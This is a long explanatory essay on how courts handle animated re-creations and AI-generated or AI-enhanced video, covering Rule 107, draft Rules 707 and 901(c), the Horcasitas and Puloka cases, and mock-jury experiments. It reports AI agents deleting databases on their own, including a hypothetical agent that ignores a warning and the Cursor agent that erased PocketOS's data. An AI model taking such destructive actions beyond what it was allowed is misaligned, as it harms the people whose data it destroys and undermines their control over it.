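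An animation also contains details that aren't part of any expert's opinion. In *Duenas*, Carley Ward had reasons for the order of the first four shots, and an eyewitness's account agreed with it, but Parris Ward admitted numbering the last three arbitrarily. Those three hit only parked vehicles, so any error in their order did no harm, but such details matter more when they are what the parties dispute.

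### Watching it happen

Some judges worry that an animation makes hearing an opinion about an event feel like seeing the event itself. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several southeastern states, considered this in *Hinkle v. City of Clarksburg West Virginia* (1996). A police officer had shot and killed Bea Wilson, who was drunk and armed with a shotgun, after a ten-minute standoff. Wilson's family said that the officer shot him in the back. The officers said that Wilson had raised the gun, and they played the jury an animation of their version. It ended by showing the bullet's path through Wilson's arm, chest and back, lined up with a hole in the wall.

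The court had dealt with a similar problem in a case about faulty brakes, where it rejected a filmed reconstruction by General Motors. The driver had crashed at night on a sharp downhill curve, but General Motors filmed an experienced driver on a flat, straight track in daylight. The court held that a video presented as a re-creation of an event must be substantially similar to that event, because jurors may find it so lifelike that they can no longer picture the other side's version.

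In *Hinkle*, the judges saw no practical difference between a filmed re-creation and an animated one, but they declined to decide whether animations must meet the same standard. They were satisfied that the jurors had understood the animated film as an illustration of an opinion, because the trial judge had told them it was and they knew the shooting was in dispute. Neither reason shows what the jurors took from the film. The film was probably right about the main point, because the physical evidence favored the officers' version. The officer had fired downward from a staircase, and Wilson's chest wound was higher than the one in his back. The court still encouraged trial judges to watch such films without the jury before ruling on them.

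A judge may exclude an animation even when it is offered only to illustrate an expert's opinion. Bourn and Webster describe *Dugle v. Norfolk Southern*, a 2010 case in which a train hit a deputy sheriff's car. The deputy's expert offered an animation of the collision from the deputy's point of view, saying that it merely illustrated an opinion about the deputy's head movements. The judge excluded it, finding that it could leave jurors with an "indelible impression" of what the deputy had seen and that nobody can cross-examine an animation. Bourn and Webster also describe an Arkansas case in which the judge allowed an over-the-shoulder view of an oncoming truck, with the company's logo visible. The injured driver could not testify to what had happened, but other witnesses had supplied the details.

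A Connecticut trial depended on this kind of viewpoint. In January 2003, Robert Murtha, a police officer in Hartford, shot the driver of a stolen car. Murtha reported that the car had hit him. He then learned that another cruiser's dashboard camera had recorded the shooting. The video showed that the car had not hit him, and that he had run alongside it and fired as it sped away. At trial, Murtha said that in the stress of the moment he had thought the car was coming at him. If that belief was reasonable, the shooting was lawful even though he was mistaken.

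Feigenson and Spiesel (2010) analyzed the defense's film in The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants. The film opens with the real dashboard video. As the stolen car starts to move, the picture freezes and becomes an animation. The view swings around to just behind Murtha, with the headlights shining into the viewer's eyes, and holds there before returning to the dashboard camera's position. The prosecutor objected that this was not what the video showed. Judge Christine Keller ruled that the film was a reasonably fair and accurate depiction of what Murtha thought he saw, and instructed the jury that it was not a precise reenactment. The jury acquitted Murtha in October 2006, though it is not known how much the film contributed.

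The ruling makes legal sense, because Murtha's belief was the issue. But the only source for that belief was Murtha, who had already changed his account once, and video of the event could not disprove an animation of what he thought. Feigenson and Spiesel found that the animation differed from the real footage in ways that helped him. In the animation, the car pulled out at a sharper angle, making him appear partly in front of it, and he walked slowly where the video showed him running. Opening with real footage also made the animation more credible. Feigenson and Spiesel suggested labeling the two parts or separating them with a brief black screen.

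Three trial consultants replied in the same magazine. Ted Brooks argued that the freeze gave jurors much longer to look than anyone had at the scene, and that they should not have seen the film unedited. Jason Barnes and Brian Patterson thought instead that the defense had made a mistake by using a slow transition, which drew attention to the change in the car's position. A straight cut would have avoided this, they wrote. They also advised prosecutors to respond with an inexpensive overhead diagram. Their advice to each side was sensible advocacy, but a cut that hides a mismatch makes the film more persuasive without making it more accurate.

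### Rule 107

For decades, federal judges used broad general powers to regulate illustrations such as animated reenactments. Since December 2024, Federal Rule of Evidence 107 has specifically governed illustrative aids, which help a jury understand evidence or argument but are not themselves evidence. A judge may allow an aid unless the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion, misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweighs how much it helps the jury understand.

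The wording resembles Rule 403, except that usefulness for comprehension replaces probative value, because an illustrative aid has no probative value of its own. Its value comes entirely from the testimony it illustrates (Colorado Lawyer, 2026), so animating a weak opinion does not make it stronger evidence.

The rule also bars jurors from having an aid during deliberations unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause. *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* explains that jurors who see the aid without the witness present may put too much emphasis on the testimony it accompanied, or misunderstand the aid's purpose. When practicable, the aid must go into the trial record, which lets an appeals court see what the jury saw. The rule leaves it to trial judges to decide whether the other side gets to see the aid in advance.

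Older opinions use some terms differently, because the committee changed the vocabulary. The courts in *Serge* and *Duenas* called the animations "demonstrative evidence", meaning illustrations. The committee prefers to reserve that term for exhibits that prove a fact by demonstration. It also lists computer simulations among its examples of illustrative aids, so a party could show a simulation merely to explain a principle, without offering its result as proof. Under Rule 107, how a party uses a film matters, not the software that made it.

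The Eastern District of Louisiana applied the rule to an animation in *Williams v. Tregre* (2025), a lawsuit over a deputy's use of force. The deputy's side objected that the plaintiffs' film used some facts selectively and omitted others. The judge allowed the film only alongside testimony, and only if the plaintiffs laid a foundation for it and made clear to the jury that it was an illustration, not a re-creation. They could not play it in their opening statement, and it could not come into evidence or go to the jury room. The judge expected cross-examination and a jury instruction to address the omissions.

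Glover, Patel and Yu (2025), in *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts*, counted at least 18 federal decisions that addressed the rule in its first ten months. In a Nebraska case, the judge refused to exclude an expert's animations before trial. In *Roland v. inMusic*, a patent case, jurors had taken a chart into their deliberations, and the appeals court ruled that any error was harmless because the chart did not differ in substance from evidence they already had. The most useful decision for AI explanations may come from a New York dispute over two software programs, in which one side had made videos out of screenshots. The judge held that the party could use the videos as evidence if someone authenticated the screenshots, and otherwise as illustrative aids.

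Most of these rulings are short, and appeals courts have said little so far. States have begun to copy the rule. North Dakota's version, *Rule 107. Illustrative Aids*, uses the same test and took effect in March 2026.

### The deleted database in court

These rules don't bind a company's review board, but they help in analyzing its film. The film combines a record of actions with a theory of motive, and a court would treat the two very differently.

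| Part of the case | Where it comes from | What a judge would probably require |
|---|---|---|
| The warning appears in the output of action 37, and action 38 deletes the database | The log | A witness who can authenticate the log |
| The warning fills the screen, and the robot pauses | The animator | A change to the film, if the other side objects that these details mislead |
| The robot notices the warning and chooses to ignore it | Someone's opinion about what happened inside the model | An expert whose opinion passes Rule 702 |
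| The results of rerunning the agent with and without the warning | A new computation | Proof that the method is reliable and the conditions match |

A plain replay of the 40 actions could qualify as evidence, not just as an illustration. Under Rule 1006, a summary can itself be evidence if the records are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in meet that test, though 40 log entries do not. The National Law Review describes a shipping case in which the judge admitted a video reconstruction that included radio traffic and voices from the bridge of the ship Aris T. No party contested the video's accuracy, and it dominated two weeks of trial. A replay can be evidence only if the underlying record is reliable, so the company would need a witness who could explain how the software writes its log and whether an agent could have altered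 it.

An engineer who knows the logging system can testify that the warning was in the output, but not that the model registered it. Supporting the film's account of motive would take a different witness, one who has an opinion about the model's processing and can defend the method behind it. If the animator worked instead from the agent's later explanation, the film would match that explanation exactly but still have only the first of the two links. Murtha could at least take the stand and answer questions about what he had seen, and his belief was itself a legal issue. A model can generate more text when questioned, but that text has the same weakness as the original explanation.

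Reruns are the best source for such an opinion, but their conditions may differ from those of the original event, as they did in the General Motors test on a flat road in daylight. Engineers might rerun a newer version of the model, shorten the log before action 37 or give the agent different permissions. The company would have to show that the conditions matched in every respect likely to affect the result.

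The films also differ in style. The *Serge* film had no facial expressions, lifelike movement or storytelling, and the California Supreme Court noted that the figures in *Duenas* were expressionless and gave "no hint of specific thoughts or emotions". The prosecutor in *Duenas* did argue about the gunman's state of mind, but inferred it from the expert's testimony that he had fired the fatal shot from four to six feet away. The jurors could accept or reject that inference. The board's film builds the inference into the animation, through the turn of the robot's head and the pause before the deletion.

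A judge might well let the company show a version without those details, in which the warning appears at its actual size within the output and the deletion follows at its logged time. The company could show a robot noticing the warning only if an expert would testify that the model noticed it. Another expert could then present a film in which the software cuts off the output, so the warning never reaches the model. If both opinions satisfied Rule 702, both films would be fair and accurate in the courts' sense, and the jurors would still have to decide which expert to believe.

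## When the image itself is made by AI

Each of the two experts in the database case could defend a film by explaining the opinion behind it. The courtroom animators could explain their choices, too. In *Duenas*, Parris Ward could tell the court that he had numbered the last three shots arbitrarily. But if a company types a description of an incident into a video generator, there may be nobody who can explain why a detail is in the film.

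Most video generators start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a clip remains. At each step, a network trained on a vast number of videos estimates what a clip matching the user's description would look like. A description such as "a robot deletes a database despite a warning" doesn't specify how long the robot waits or where it looks, but every frame has to show the robot doing something, so the network fills in whatever its training makes likely. The same description with different starting noise gives a different clip.

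If the company generates ten clips and the robot hesitates in six, then whether the board sees it hesitate is partly luck. Even if the robot hesitated in all ten, the detail would be no better supported, because the network may have learned from movies that robots pause before doing something terrible. A human animator can also invent a pause, but a lawyer can ask the animator where it came from.

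### Three defects

The robot's pause is an example of unreliable content, meaning the image shows something its makers have no good grounds for. AI-made images can have two other defects, and courts deal with them under different rules.

One problem is false attribution, in which an image presents one person's words or thoughts as someone else's. If the film gave the robot a voice and the company's press office wrote its line, "I saw the warning and went ahead anyway," viewers would hear the press office's theory as the robot's own account.

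The other is passing off a fabrication as a recording. The company might generate a clip of a terminal window flashing the warning and tell the board it was a screen capture from the day of the deletion.

An image can have one of these defects without the others. The Cursor agent that deleted PocketOS's data did generate the words "I decided to do it on my own", so a film that quoted them would attribute them correctly, but they would still be poor evidence of why the deletion happened. A generated clip of the terminal could match the log in every detail and still be a fabrication, because the company called it a recording. Checking the clip against the log wouldn't expose that, so someone would have to find out where the file came from.

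### A dead man's statement

The Arizona case *State v. Horcasitas* was mainly about false attribution. In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation at a traffic light. The case went to trial twice, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length. The first jury's guilty verdicts did not stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. The second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defense and convicted him of manslaughter.

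At the sentencing on May 1, 2025, nearly 50 people submitted written statements about Pelkey and ten spoke, as Martinson (2025) reported in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*. The last statement was a video that Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had made with her husband's help. It showed a likeness of Pelkey talking to the camera in a synthetic version of his voice. The figure's opening words included "I'm a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI" (OPB, *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*, 2025). It thanked the people who had come, told Horcasitas that in another life they could have been friends, and said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." The video also contained real footage of Pelkey, and the figure called it all "a true representation" of who he was, unlike the courtroom's portrayal of him.

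Wales had written the script. "Our goal was to make the judge cry," she said, as quoted in PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025).

"I loved that AI," Judge Todd Lang said, adding that the forgiveness felt genuine and fitted the character he had heard about that day. He then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter, the longest term available since the state had alleged no aggravating factors. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the opinion, the defense had asked for seven years and the prosecution for nine, though WOKV, a local broadcaster, put the prosecution's request at nine and a half.

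Strangely, Lang gave the longest possible sentence after seeing a video about forgiveness, and he remarked that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum. So the video can't have shortened the term. It either had no effect on the length or increased it, perhaps because a forgiving victim makes the loss seem greater.

Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, said he had received no advance notice of the video, but the defense did not object to it at the hearing. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Chris Pelkey's AI-generated victim impact statement draws criticism*, Lamm later compared the video to Geppetto putting words in Pinocchio's mouth. According to Lamm, witnesses had described Pelkey differently, saying he got out of his car at a crowded intersection, waving his arms, and challenged Horcasitas to a fight.

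### What the appeals court decided

That silence made the appeal harder, because when a defendant has not objected at the time, an Arizona appeals court looks only for fundamental error, a serious mistake that also harmed the defendant. Horcasitas argued that a lifelike re-creation gave imagined statements undeserved authority, and that this affected the judge psychologically. On September 30, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction, vacated the manslaughter sentence and ordered a new sentencing. The judges noted that no earlier Arizona case had dealt with an AI-generated depiction of a victim offered as a victim impact statement.

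The panel rejected the state's argument that the video was reliable. The state had argued that Wales was close to her brother and that the script reflected what she believed he would have said. The script was also consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read aloud at the hearing. The panel compared the video with photographs from *State v. Rose*, a case about the murder of a police officer, in which the sentencing court had seen the officer's children at his graveside. Those photographs had come close to being too prejudicial, but they recorded a real moment. The video did "not reflect actual events", the panel wrote, and showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister".

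The state's argument supports the weaker claim that Pelkey was a forgiving man. His own writing is some evidence of that, and Wales knew him far better than the judge did. But neither fact shows that he would have forgiven his killer, let alone in those words.

The panel further objected that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and what he thought and said himself. If Wales had told Judge Lang herself that her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, Lang could have recognized this as a grieving sister's opinion and discounted it accordingly. The video kept Wales out of view and made her opinion look like Pelkey's testimony.

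According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), prosecutors and the family replied that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos shown at sentencings. The figure had also said in its first words that AI had made it. The panel pointed to the figure's later claim to be a true representation of Pelkey and wrote that "[n]o disclaimer could cure that error."

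That sentence is probably narrower than a ruling against disclaimers in general, although it sounds like one. The opening disclosure explained how the picture and the voice were made but not whose opinions the voice was expressing, and the rest of the video implied that they were her brother's. The video would not have had this problem if Wales had appeared as herself and described what she thought her brother would say, even if AI had drawn every frame.

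Lang's remarks are the best evidence for the panel's view. He knew the video was made with AI, because he praised it as an AI video, but he still spoke of the forgiveness as Pelkey's. He was also a professional with a duty to sentence on proper grounds, not a juror new to the courtroom. However, this is only one judge, and establishing how often warning labels fail would require experiments.

The panel accepted the real footage embedded in the video. Brown (2026), a technology lawyer, writes in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* that the panel found the synthetic depiction too unreliable because it presented imagined statements as coming directly from the victim. The real footage may well have been just as moving, so the panel was not objecting to emotion as such, which victims' families may properly bring to a sentencing.

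The panel conceded that the record did not show precisely how the video had affected the sentence, but it found "no question it played a role" and called the sentencing fundamentally unfair on that basis. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because Lang had also heard ten speakers and Pelkey's own written words, and he might have given the same sentence without the video. Still, it is hard to see what better evidence of influence a defendant could produce than a judge's statement that he loved the exhibit.

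### The same words without the video

Wales told 404 Media that the family respects the ruling, but she thinks people have treated Judge Lang unfairly. She said Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, though Bot Mutiny points out that the remarks excerpted in the opinion refer to it several times. Wales also stressed that she made the video after the guilty verdict and that no jury saw it.

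She readily admitted she had wanted the video to influence Lang's decision. "Isn't that what you want human connection to be?" she asked Gault (2026) in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*. She argued that nobody walks out of a movie complaining that it was too powerful, and that a family with a couple of hours to convey a 37-year life should be able to use every means it has. She compared the ruling to 19th-century courts' suspicion of photography.

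The comparison with photography supports her argument less than it seems to. Courts came to accept photographs because a witness could confirm that they showed what had been in front of the camera, but no witness can confirm a speech that never took place. Her point about time is stronger, because the law lets families try to make a judge understand who they have lost, and a written statement read aloud does this badly.

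Wales expects to return and read the script herself. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." According to Gault, Lang is due to preside again, and the hearing had no date as of early October.

The second hearing will therefore resemble an experiment on persuasion beyond accuracy, because the same judge will hear the same words and only the form will change. It can't be a clean experiment, since Lang has already seen the video and knows that an appeals court faulted him for relying on it. If he imposes 10.5 years again, that could mean that the video never mattered or that he still remembers it.

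### Sixteen times the pixels

*Washington v. Puloka* (2024) involved a dispute over using AI to make a real recording clearer. Joshua Puloka was charged with killing three people in a shooting outside a bar near Seattle in 2021, and said he had acted in self-defense. A bystander had filmed part of the shooting on a phone, but the footage was blurry. The defense hired a filmmaker, who ran the video through a commercial AI program that sharpens and enlarges footage.

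Enlarging a video always creates pixels that the camera did not record. An ordinary program calculates them with a fixed formula. If one original pixel has a brightness of 100 and the next has 140, it might put a pixel of 120 between them. The result looks soft, but anyone can repeat the calculation. An AI program adds detail based on patterns it learned from other footage, such as a crisp edge where the original has a smear. The edge may be accurate, but it comes from the other footage as much as from the scene.

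A forensic video analyst testifying for the prosecution said the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. At most about one pixel in 16 could therefore have come straight from the phone. The analyst also found that the program had removed some information from the original and added new shapes. The defense's expert did not know what footage the program was trained on.

Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version in March 2024. Washington uses the *Frye* test, and the defense had not shown that forensic video analysts generally accept such programs. McCullough also thought the enhanced video would confuse the issues and lead to a trial within the trial about how the program worked. His decision did not keep the original video from the jury.

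Even if the enhancement was accurate where it mattered, it hid how much the phone had failed to capture, which viewers could see from the blur in the original. A juror who would have said "I can't tell whether he has a gun" might now feel able to tell. *Puloka* is a trial court's ruling, so other judges don't have to follow it. A maker of such software could also meet McCullough's main objection by testing the program on footage for which a sharp original exists.

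### Proposed Rule 707

Puloka's lawyers called an expert, whom the prosecution could question, but the federal rules leave a gap when a party offers an AI system's output without one. Furman (2026) describes this gap in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, written for the committee he chairs, a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the rules. If an expert relies on an AI system, Rule 702 requires the expert's method to be reliable. It is unclear whether the rule applies if a party instead introduces the output through someone who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. The hearsay rule, which keeps out many statements made outside court, probably doesn't help either, because its purpose is to make people available for cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

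The committee responded with proposed Rule 707, which it released for public comment in August 2025. Under that version, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same conclusion would be expert testimony from a person. This would prevent parties from avoiding the reliability test by not calling an expert.

Commenters disagreed about whether the rule was needed. A few told the committee to wait, saying there was no problem yet and the technology was changing. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association were among many who replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. If they are right, waiting would mostly harm defendants who can't afford their own expert.

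Commenters agreed more widely that the term "machine-generated" covered too much. Some also wanted the opposing party to get notice, and some wanted requirements for AI evidence separate from Rule 702. Furman points out a difficulty with separate requirements, which is that the same output would face different rules depending on whether an expert presented it.

Commenters disagreed most sharply over whether AI output should ever be admitted without an expert. Some said it never should. Others said that unbiased validation tests could establish reliability just as well, and that future systems might even validate themselves. The case for validation tests is good when the correct answers are known. A face-matching program can be run on 10,000 pairs of photographs of known people, and a judge can learn more from the number of wrong matches than from most experts. No such test exists for a film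 explaining why an agent deleted a database, because nobody has a collection of agents whose real reasons are known.

At its May 7, 2026 meeting, the committee revised the rule and did not yet recommend it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" rather than machine-generated evidence. It keeps the four requirements of Rule 702, and meeting them would ordinarily take an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" a judge could rely on other proof. The draft also requires reasonable notice so that the other side has a fair chance to respond, which Lamm said he never had.

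The compromise seems sensible for face matching and similar tools, but it is less clear whether it would cover generated video. The draft defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions", which fits programs that score or classify things. It is a stretch to say that a video generator predicts pixels. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) added the word "content" to its own, similar definition in 2023.

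Whether draft Rule 707 applies also depends on how a party uses the film. If the company in the database case offered its film as proof that the agent noticed the warning, the rule would probably apply, since a human witness could say the same thing only as an expert. If the company used the film merely to illustrate an engineer's testimony, it would be an illustrative aid under Rule 107, and Rule 707 would not apply. The draft rule also would not have changed the result in a case like *Horcasitas*, because the federal rules of evidence mostly don't apply at sentencing. The Arizona panel relied instead on the defendant's right to a fair procedure.

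In his report for the June 3 and 4, 2026 meeting of the Standing Committee, which oversees his advisory committee, Furman asked for no action on Rule 707 and left further study to the advisory committee's fall meeting. The rule is still a proposal, so it binds no federal court. To become law, it needs the approval of the advisory committee, the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, after which Congress has at least seven months to block it. It could realistically take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, or later if there is a second round of public comment.

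### Deepfakes and Rule 901(c)

Rule 707 deals with evidence that everyone agrees an AI system produced. It would not help against a deepfake, which is a fabrication presented as a genuine recording. The ordinary safeguard against deepfakes is authentication, but the party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. A judge who thinks there is a 40% chance that the video is genuine may still have to let the jury see it.

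The advisory committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) that would raise the standard in two steps. A party who says that a recording is an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. If the party did, the recording's proponent would have to show that it was more likely than not authentic before the judge could admit it. The judge would then exclude the recording with a 40% chance of being authentic. The committee has held this draft in reserve without publishing it for comment, and in May 2026 it postponed the subject of deepfakes to the same fall meeting as Rule 707.

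In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court applied existing rules and reached a result much like the draft's first step. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes the case. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device that recorded it, but she recognized her bedroom, her clothes and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The court held that this was enough to authenticate the video. The defense had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had altered this recording.

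A threshold like this is necessary, because otherwise anyone caught on camera could keep the video out of court just by suggesting that AI made it. But recognizing a room or a tattoo will become weaker evidence as generators improve, since a forger with a few photographs could reproduce either one. The threshold also favors whoever holds the original files. If an AI company showed a regulator a screen recording of its agent at work, the regulator would need evidence of fabrication to challenge it under the draft rule, and most of that evidence would be on the company's computers.

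## What mock-jury experiments found

The Arizona appeals court could not tell what sentence Judge Lang would have imposed without the video of Christopher Pelkey, because a court normally hears a case only once. An experimenter can present the same case to hundreds of people, show an animation to a randomly chosen half, and compare the verdicts.

Participants in mock-jury experiments are rarely real jurors. In 1955, researchers recorded several federal juries deliberating. The protests that followed led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room, according to *Jury Decision Making*, a review of the field. Researchers who want to test an exhibit therefore use mock jurors, who are usually students.

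### A fall or a jump

In one of the earliest and most cited experiments on courtroom animation, Kassin and Dunn (1997) asked mock jurors to decide how a man had fallen to his death from a building. One side said he had slipped, and the other said he had jumped. In some versions of the trial, his body landed 5 to 10 feet from the building, and in others, 20 to 25 feet. Some jurors only heard a description of where he landed, and others saw an animation.

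The distance matters because a falling body keeps roughly the horizontal speed it started with. If the roof was 64 feet up, for example, the fall would take about two seconds:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 64}{32}} = 2$$

To land 5 to 10 feet out, the man would have to leave the roof at 2.5 to 5 feet per second, a walking pace at most. To land 20 to 25 feet out, he would need 10 to 12.5 feet per second, or about 7 to 8.5 miles per hour. People who slip off a roof aren't usually running, so the longer distance suggests a jump.

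An animation that was neutral between the two theories brought the jurors' judgments closer to this physical evidence, but one that showed the man slipping or jumping, in line with one side's theory, could draw them away from it. The most worrying result, described in The Conversation's *Computer generated images influence trial results*, is that many participants accepted that a man who merely fell could land 20 to 25 feet from the building if the animation showed it. Norris (2014), in *The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making*, takes this as a sign of how poorly people understand falling objects.

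The neutral result is good evidence that an animation can help. Few people can work out in their heads what a distance of 20 feet implies about a fall, and an animation makes this easier.

The partisan result is harder to interpret. Jurors who don't know how far a falling man travels may assume that nobody would show an impossible fall in court. They would then be trusting a false claim about physics, which they might have trusted just as much if a witness had stated it. Separating the effect of the claim from that of the film would require another group that hears a witness make the same claim. Either way, the film left these jurors' judgments further from the physical evidence than they should have been.

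### Bullets and still frames

Meyer (1999), in *A study of the persuasiveness of animation*, tested whether motion makes these films persuasive. Participants read the transcript of the trial of a woman who had shot and killed her husband, which turned on whether she shot him on purpose or by accident while they wrestled over the gun. Some participants then watched an animation of one side's version, others saw still frames from the same animation, and a third group saw no images. The path of the bullet through the man's body matched the prosecution's images but contradicted the defense's.

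The prosecution's animation significantly increased people's confidence that the killing was intentional, but the stills from it did not. Neither the defense's animation nor its stills made a significant difference.

Stills are a better control than plain text because they keep the figures, colors and viewpoint the same. But a few frames usually leave out information that a film can show, such as how long a gun stays pointed at someone before it fires. So Meyer has decent evidence that the moving version persuaded people more, but this could be because it contained more information.

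The defense result is more reassuring than Kassin and Dunn's because an animation that conflicted with the physical evidence failed to persuade mock jurors. But relying heavily on this result would be a mistake.

One film showed a deliberate killing and the other a struggle, so they differed in more than how well they fit the bullet's path. People may have favored one story before they saw any images. Kassin and Dunn avoided this problem by varying where the body landed, which let them pair the same theory with evidence for and against it.

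### Two minutes of a four-hour trial

In *Seeing is believing; or is it?*, Bennett, Leibman and Fetter (1999) expected computer simulations to sway juries but found no sign that they did. They based their case on a real accident in Indiana, in which a 16-year-old they call Dawn McKey pulled out onto a state road in front of a pizza company's van and suffered massive brain injuries. The speed limit was 55 miles per hour, but a sign before the intersection advised 40. Dawn's expert calculated from how far the vehicles slid that the van was going 50 when it hit her.

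Some of the mock jurors saw seven short simulations from the original trial, totaling about two minutes. The first showed the collision as the expert believed it had happened, and later ones showed the van passing safely at 40 or 45 miles per hour. At 40, it missed Dawn's car by about 62 feet. The other jurors heard the same expert give the same conclusions, including the 62-foot gap, with an aerial photograph and a chart of the road instead of the simulations.

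In the first study, 525 students watched a videotaped trial of about four hours that included a defense expert's testimony, closing arguments and 22 instructions from the judge. They then formed juries of six or seven and deliberated for up to two hours. Each jury divided the blame among Dawn, the pizza company and the State of Indiana, which Dawn had sued over the dangerous intersection. In the second study, 104 students stopped watching right after the expert's testimony, heard the instructions about fault, and decided alone.

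| Average share of the blame | With simulations | Without simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza company, according to juries | 17.2% | 21.2% |
| Dawn, according to juries | 63.8% | 62.7% |
| Pizza company, according to individuals | 43.2% | 39.1% |
| Dawn, according to individuals | 39.8% | 42.75% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and among the juries, the company's share moved in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Juries that saw the simulations set total damages at $3.64 million on average, compared with $3.32 million for juries that didn't, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

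A result that is "not significant" can mean that there was no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. The spread of the published verdicts helps distinguish these possibilities. For the juries, the 95% confidence interval for the simulations' effect on the company's share of blame runs from about 12 percentage points less to 4 points more, which is fairly strong evidence against a large effect in Dawn's favor. For the individuals, the interval runs from about 6 points less to 14 points more, so the second study could have missed an effect large enough to matter to a plaintiff.

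The first study also has a flaw. Only the jurors who saw the simulations heard the defense lawyer say that the van had missed Dawn's car by two feet, not 62, which Dawn's lawyer had to deny. This difference may have made the films look less conclusive than they were. The second study avoids the problem because it ended before the closing arguments.

Bennett and colleagues thought the most likely reason for the result was that the expert's words were enough. Most of the jurors had driven a car and could understand without a film that a slower van would have arrived later. The researchers also considered other reasons. Poor film quality is unlikely, since the students in the second study rated the simulations as high-quality evidence. Later testimony might have blurred the films' effect, but then the effect should have appeared when people decided immediately.

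The simulations may also have had too little time to make a difference, since the students decided within hours, while the original trial lasted 13 days. According to Norris, an experiment by Morell found that people who saw an animation with an expert's testimony remembered more two weeks later than people who saw still pictures.

In the exit survey, 38% of the jurors who saw the simulations agreed that these had led them to put more blame on the company. Yet their juries blamed the company no more than juries that had not seen the simulations. Both findings make sense if the expert's argument persuaded these jurors and they credited the simulations, while the other jurors got the same argument from the expert's words. The lawyer in the original case had concluded from interviews with jurors that the simulations were decisive. Like the survey answers, such interviews are weak evidence, because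 a juror cannot know what the verdict would have been without the exhibit.

The largest difference was between the two studies. The juries put about 63% of the blame on Dawn, while the individuals, who heard no defense evidence and did not deliberate, put about 41%. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the studies, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the defense's case from that of deliberation. Still, the 22-point gap is much larger than the simulations' three-point difference.

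### Familiar accidents

Animation might matter more for events outside jurors' experience, since they may not need a film to picture a car crash. Norris lists the experiment by Bennett and colleagues among those showing that familiarity with a case makes a difference, but Bennett and colleagues only suggested familiarity as an explanation and called for research on more complex cases.

Dunn, Salovey and Feigenson (2006) found that animations influenced verdicts about a plane crash but not about a car crash, as Wheeler and Hartley (2023) recount in *The Impact of Computer Animation Presented in Civil Versus Criminal Trials*. Familiarity is a plausible reason, since most people have been in a car on a busy road and few know what happens in a failing aircraft. But two cases differ in many ways, such as the strength of the evidence and the quality of the films, and any of these could have produced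 the result.

Wheeler and Hartley's own experiment suggests that familiarity is not the whole explanation. Their case was an ordinary road accident in which an SUV pulled out of a parking lot and ran over a cyclist. The 222 participants, all psychology students, read a short summary of the case in which an expert testified about whether the driver could have avoided the cyclist. Some read that the driver was on trial for reckless driving, and others that the cyclist was suing for damages. Some also saw an animation of the accident or stills from it.

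| Decisions against the driver | Expert's testimony only | With stills | With animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal case | 41.2% | 62.8% | 75.0% |
| Civil case | 55.6% | 55.9% | 60.5% |

In the criminal case, the animation made a significant difference compared with testimony alone. The difference between the animation and the stills was not significant, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that motion itself persuades. In the civil case, the images had no significant effect.

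Wheeler and Hartley suggest that the animation mattered more in the criminal case because the standard of proof is higher. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Many jurors who thought the driver was probably responsible may have needed the animation to become sure.

That would explain why the criminal figure rose, but not why it overtook the civil one. Given the same evidence, fewer people should decide against the driver under the stricter criminal standard, as happened among those who saw no images. But among people who saw the animation, more were willing to convict the driver of a crime than to hold the driver responsible in a civil suit. If a larger experiment found the same pattern, it would be good evidence of persuasion beyond accuracy, because anyone who is sure of a claim should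 also think it probable. But with about 37 people in each group, a gap of 14.5 points could easily be due to chance.

Wheeler and Hartley cite an experiment by Errickson and colleagues (2020) in which 3D imaging influenced jurors' decisions more than photographs or 3D-printed models did.

### An odds ratio of 5.08

In *Technology On Trial*, Rempel and Burke (2023) tested whether an animation helps a defendant even when other testimony contradicts the defendant's story. In their laboratory, 238 undergraduates read a transcript of a fictitious second-degree murder trial with testimony from eight witnesses. They then heard the defendant testify. Some only listened, some also saw a still visual aid, and some saw an animation of the defendant's account. Other important testimony supported that account in one version of the trial but not in another.

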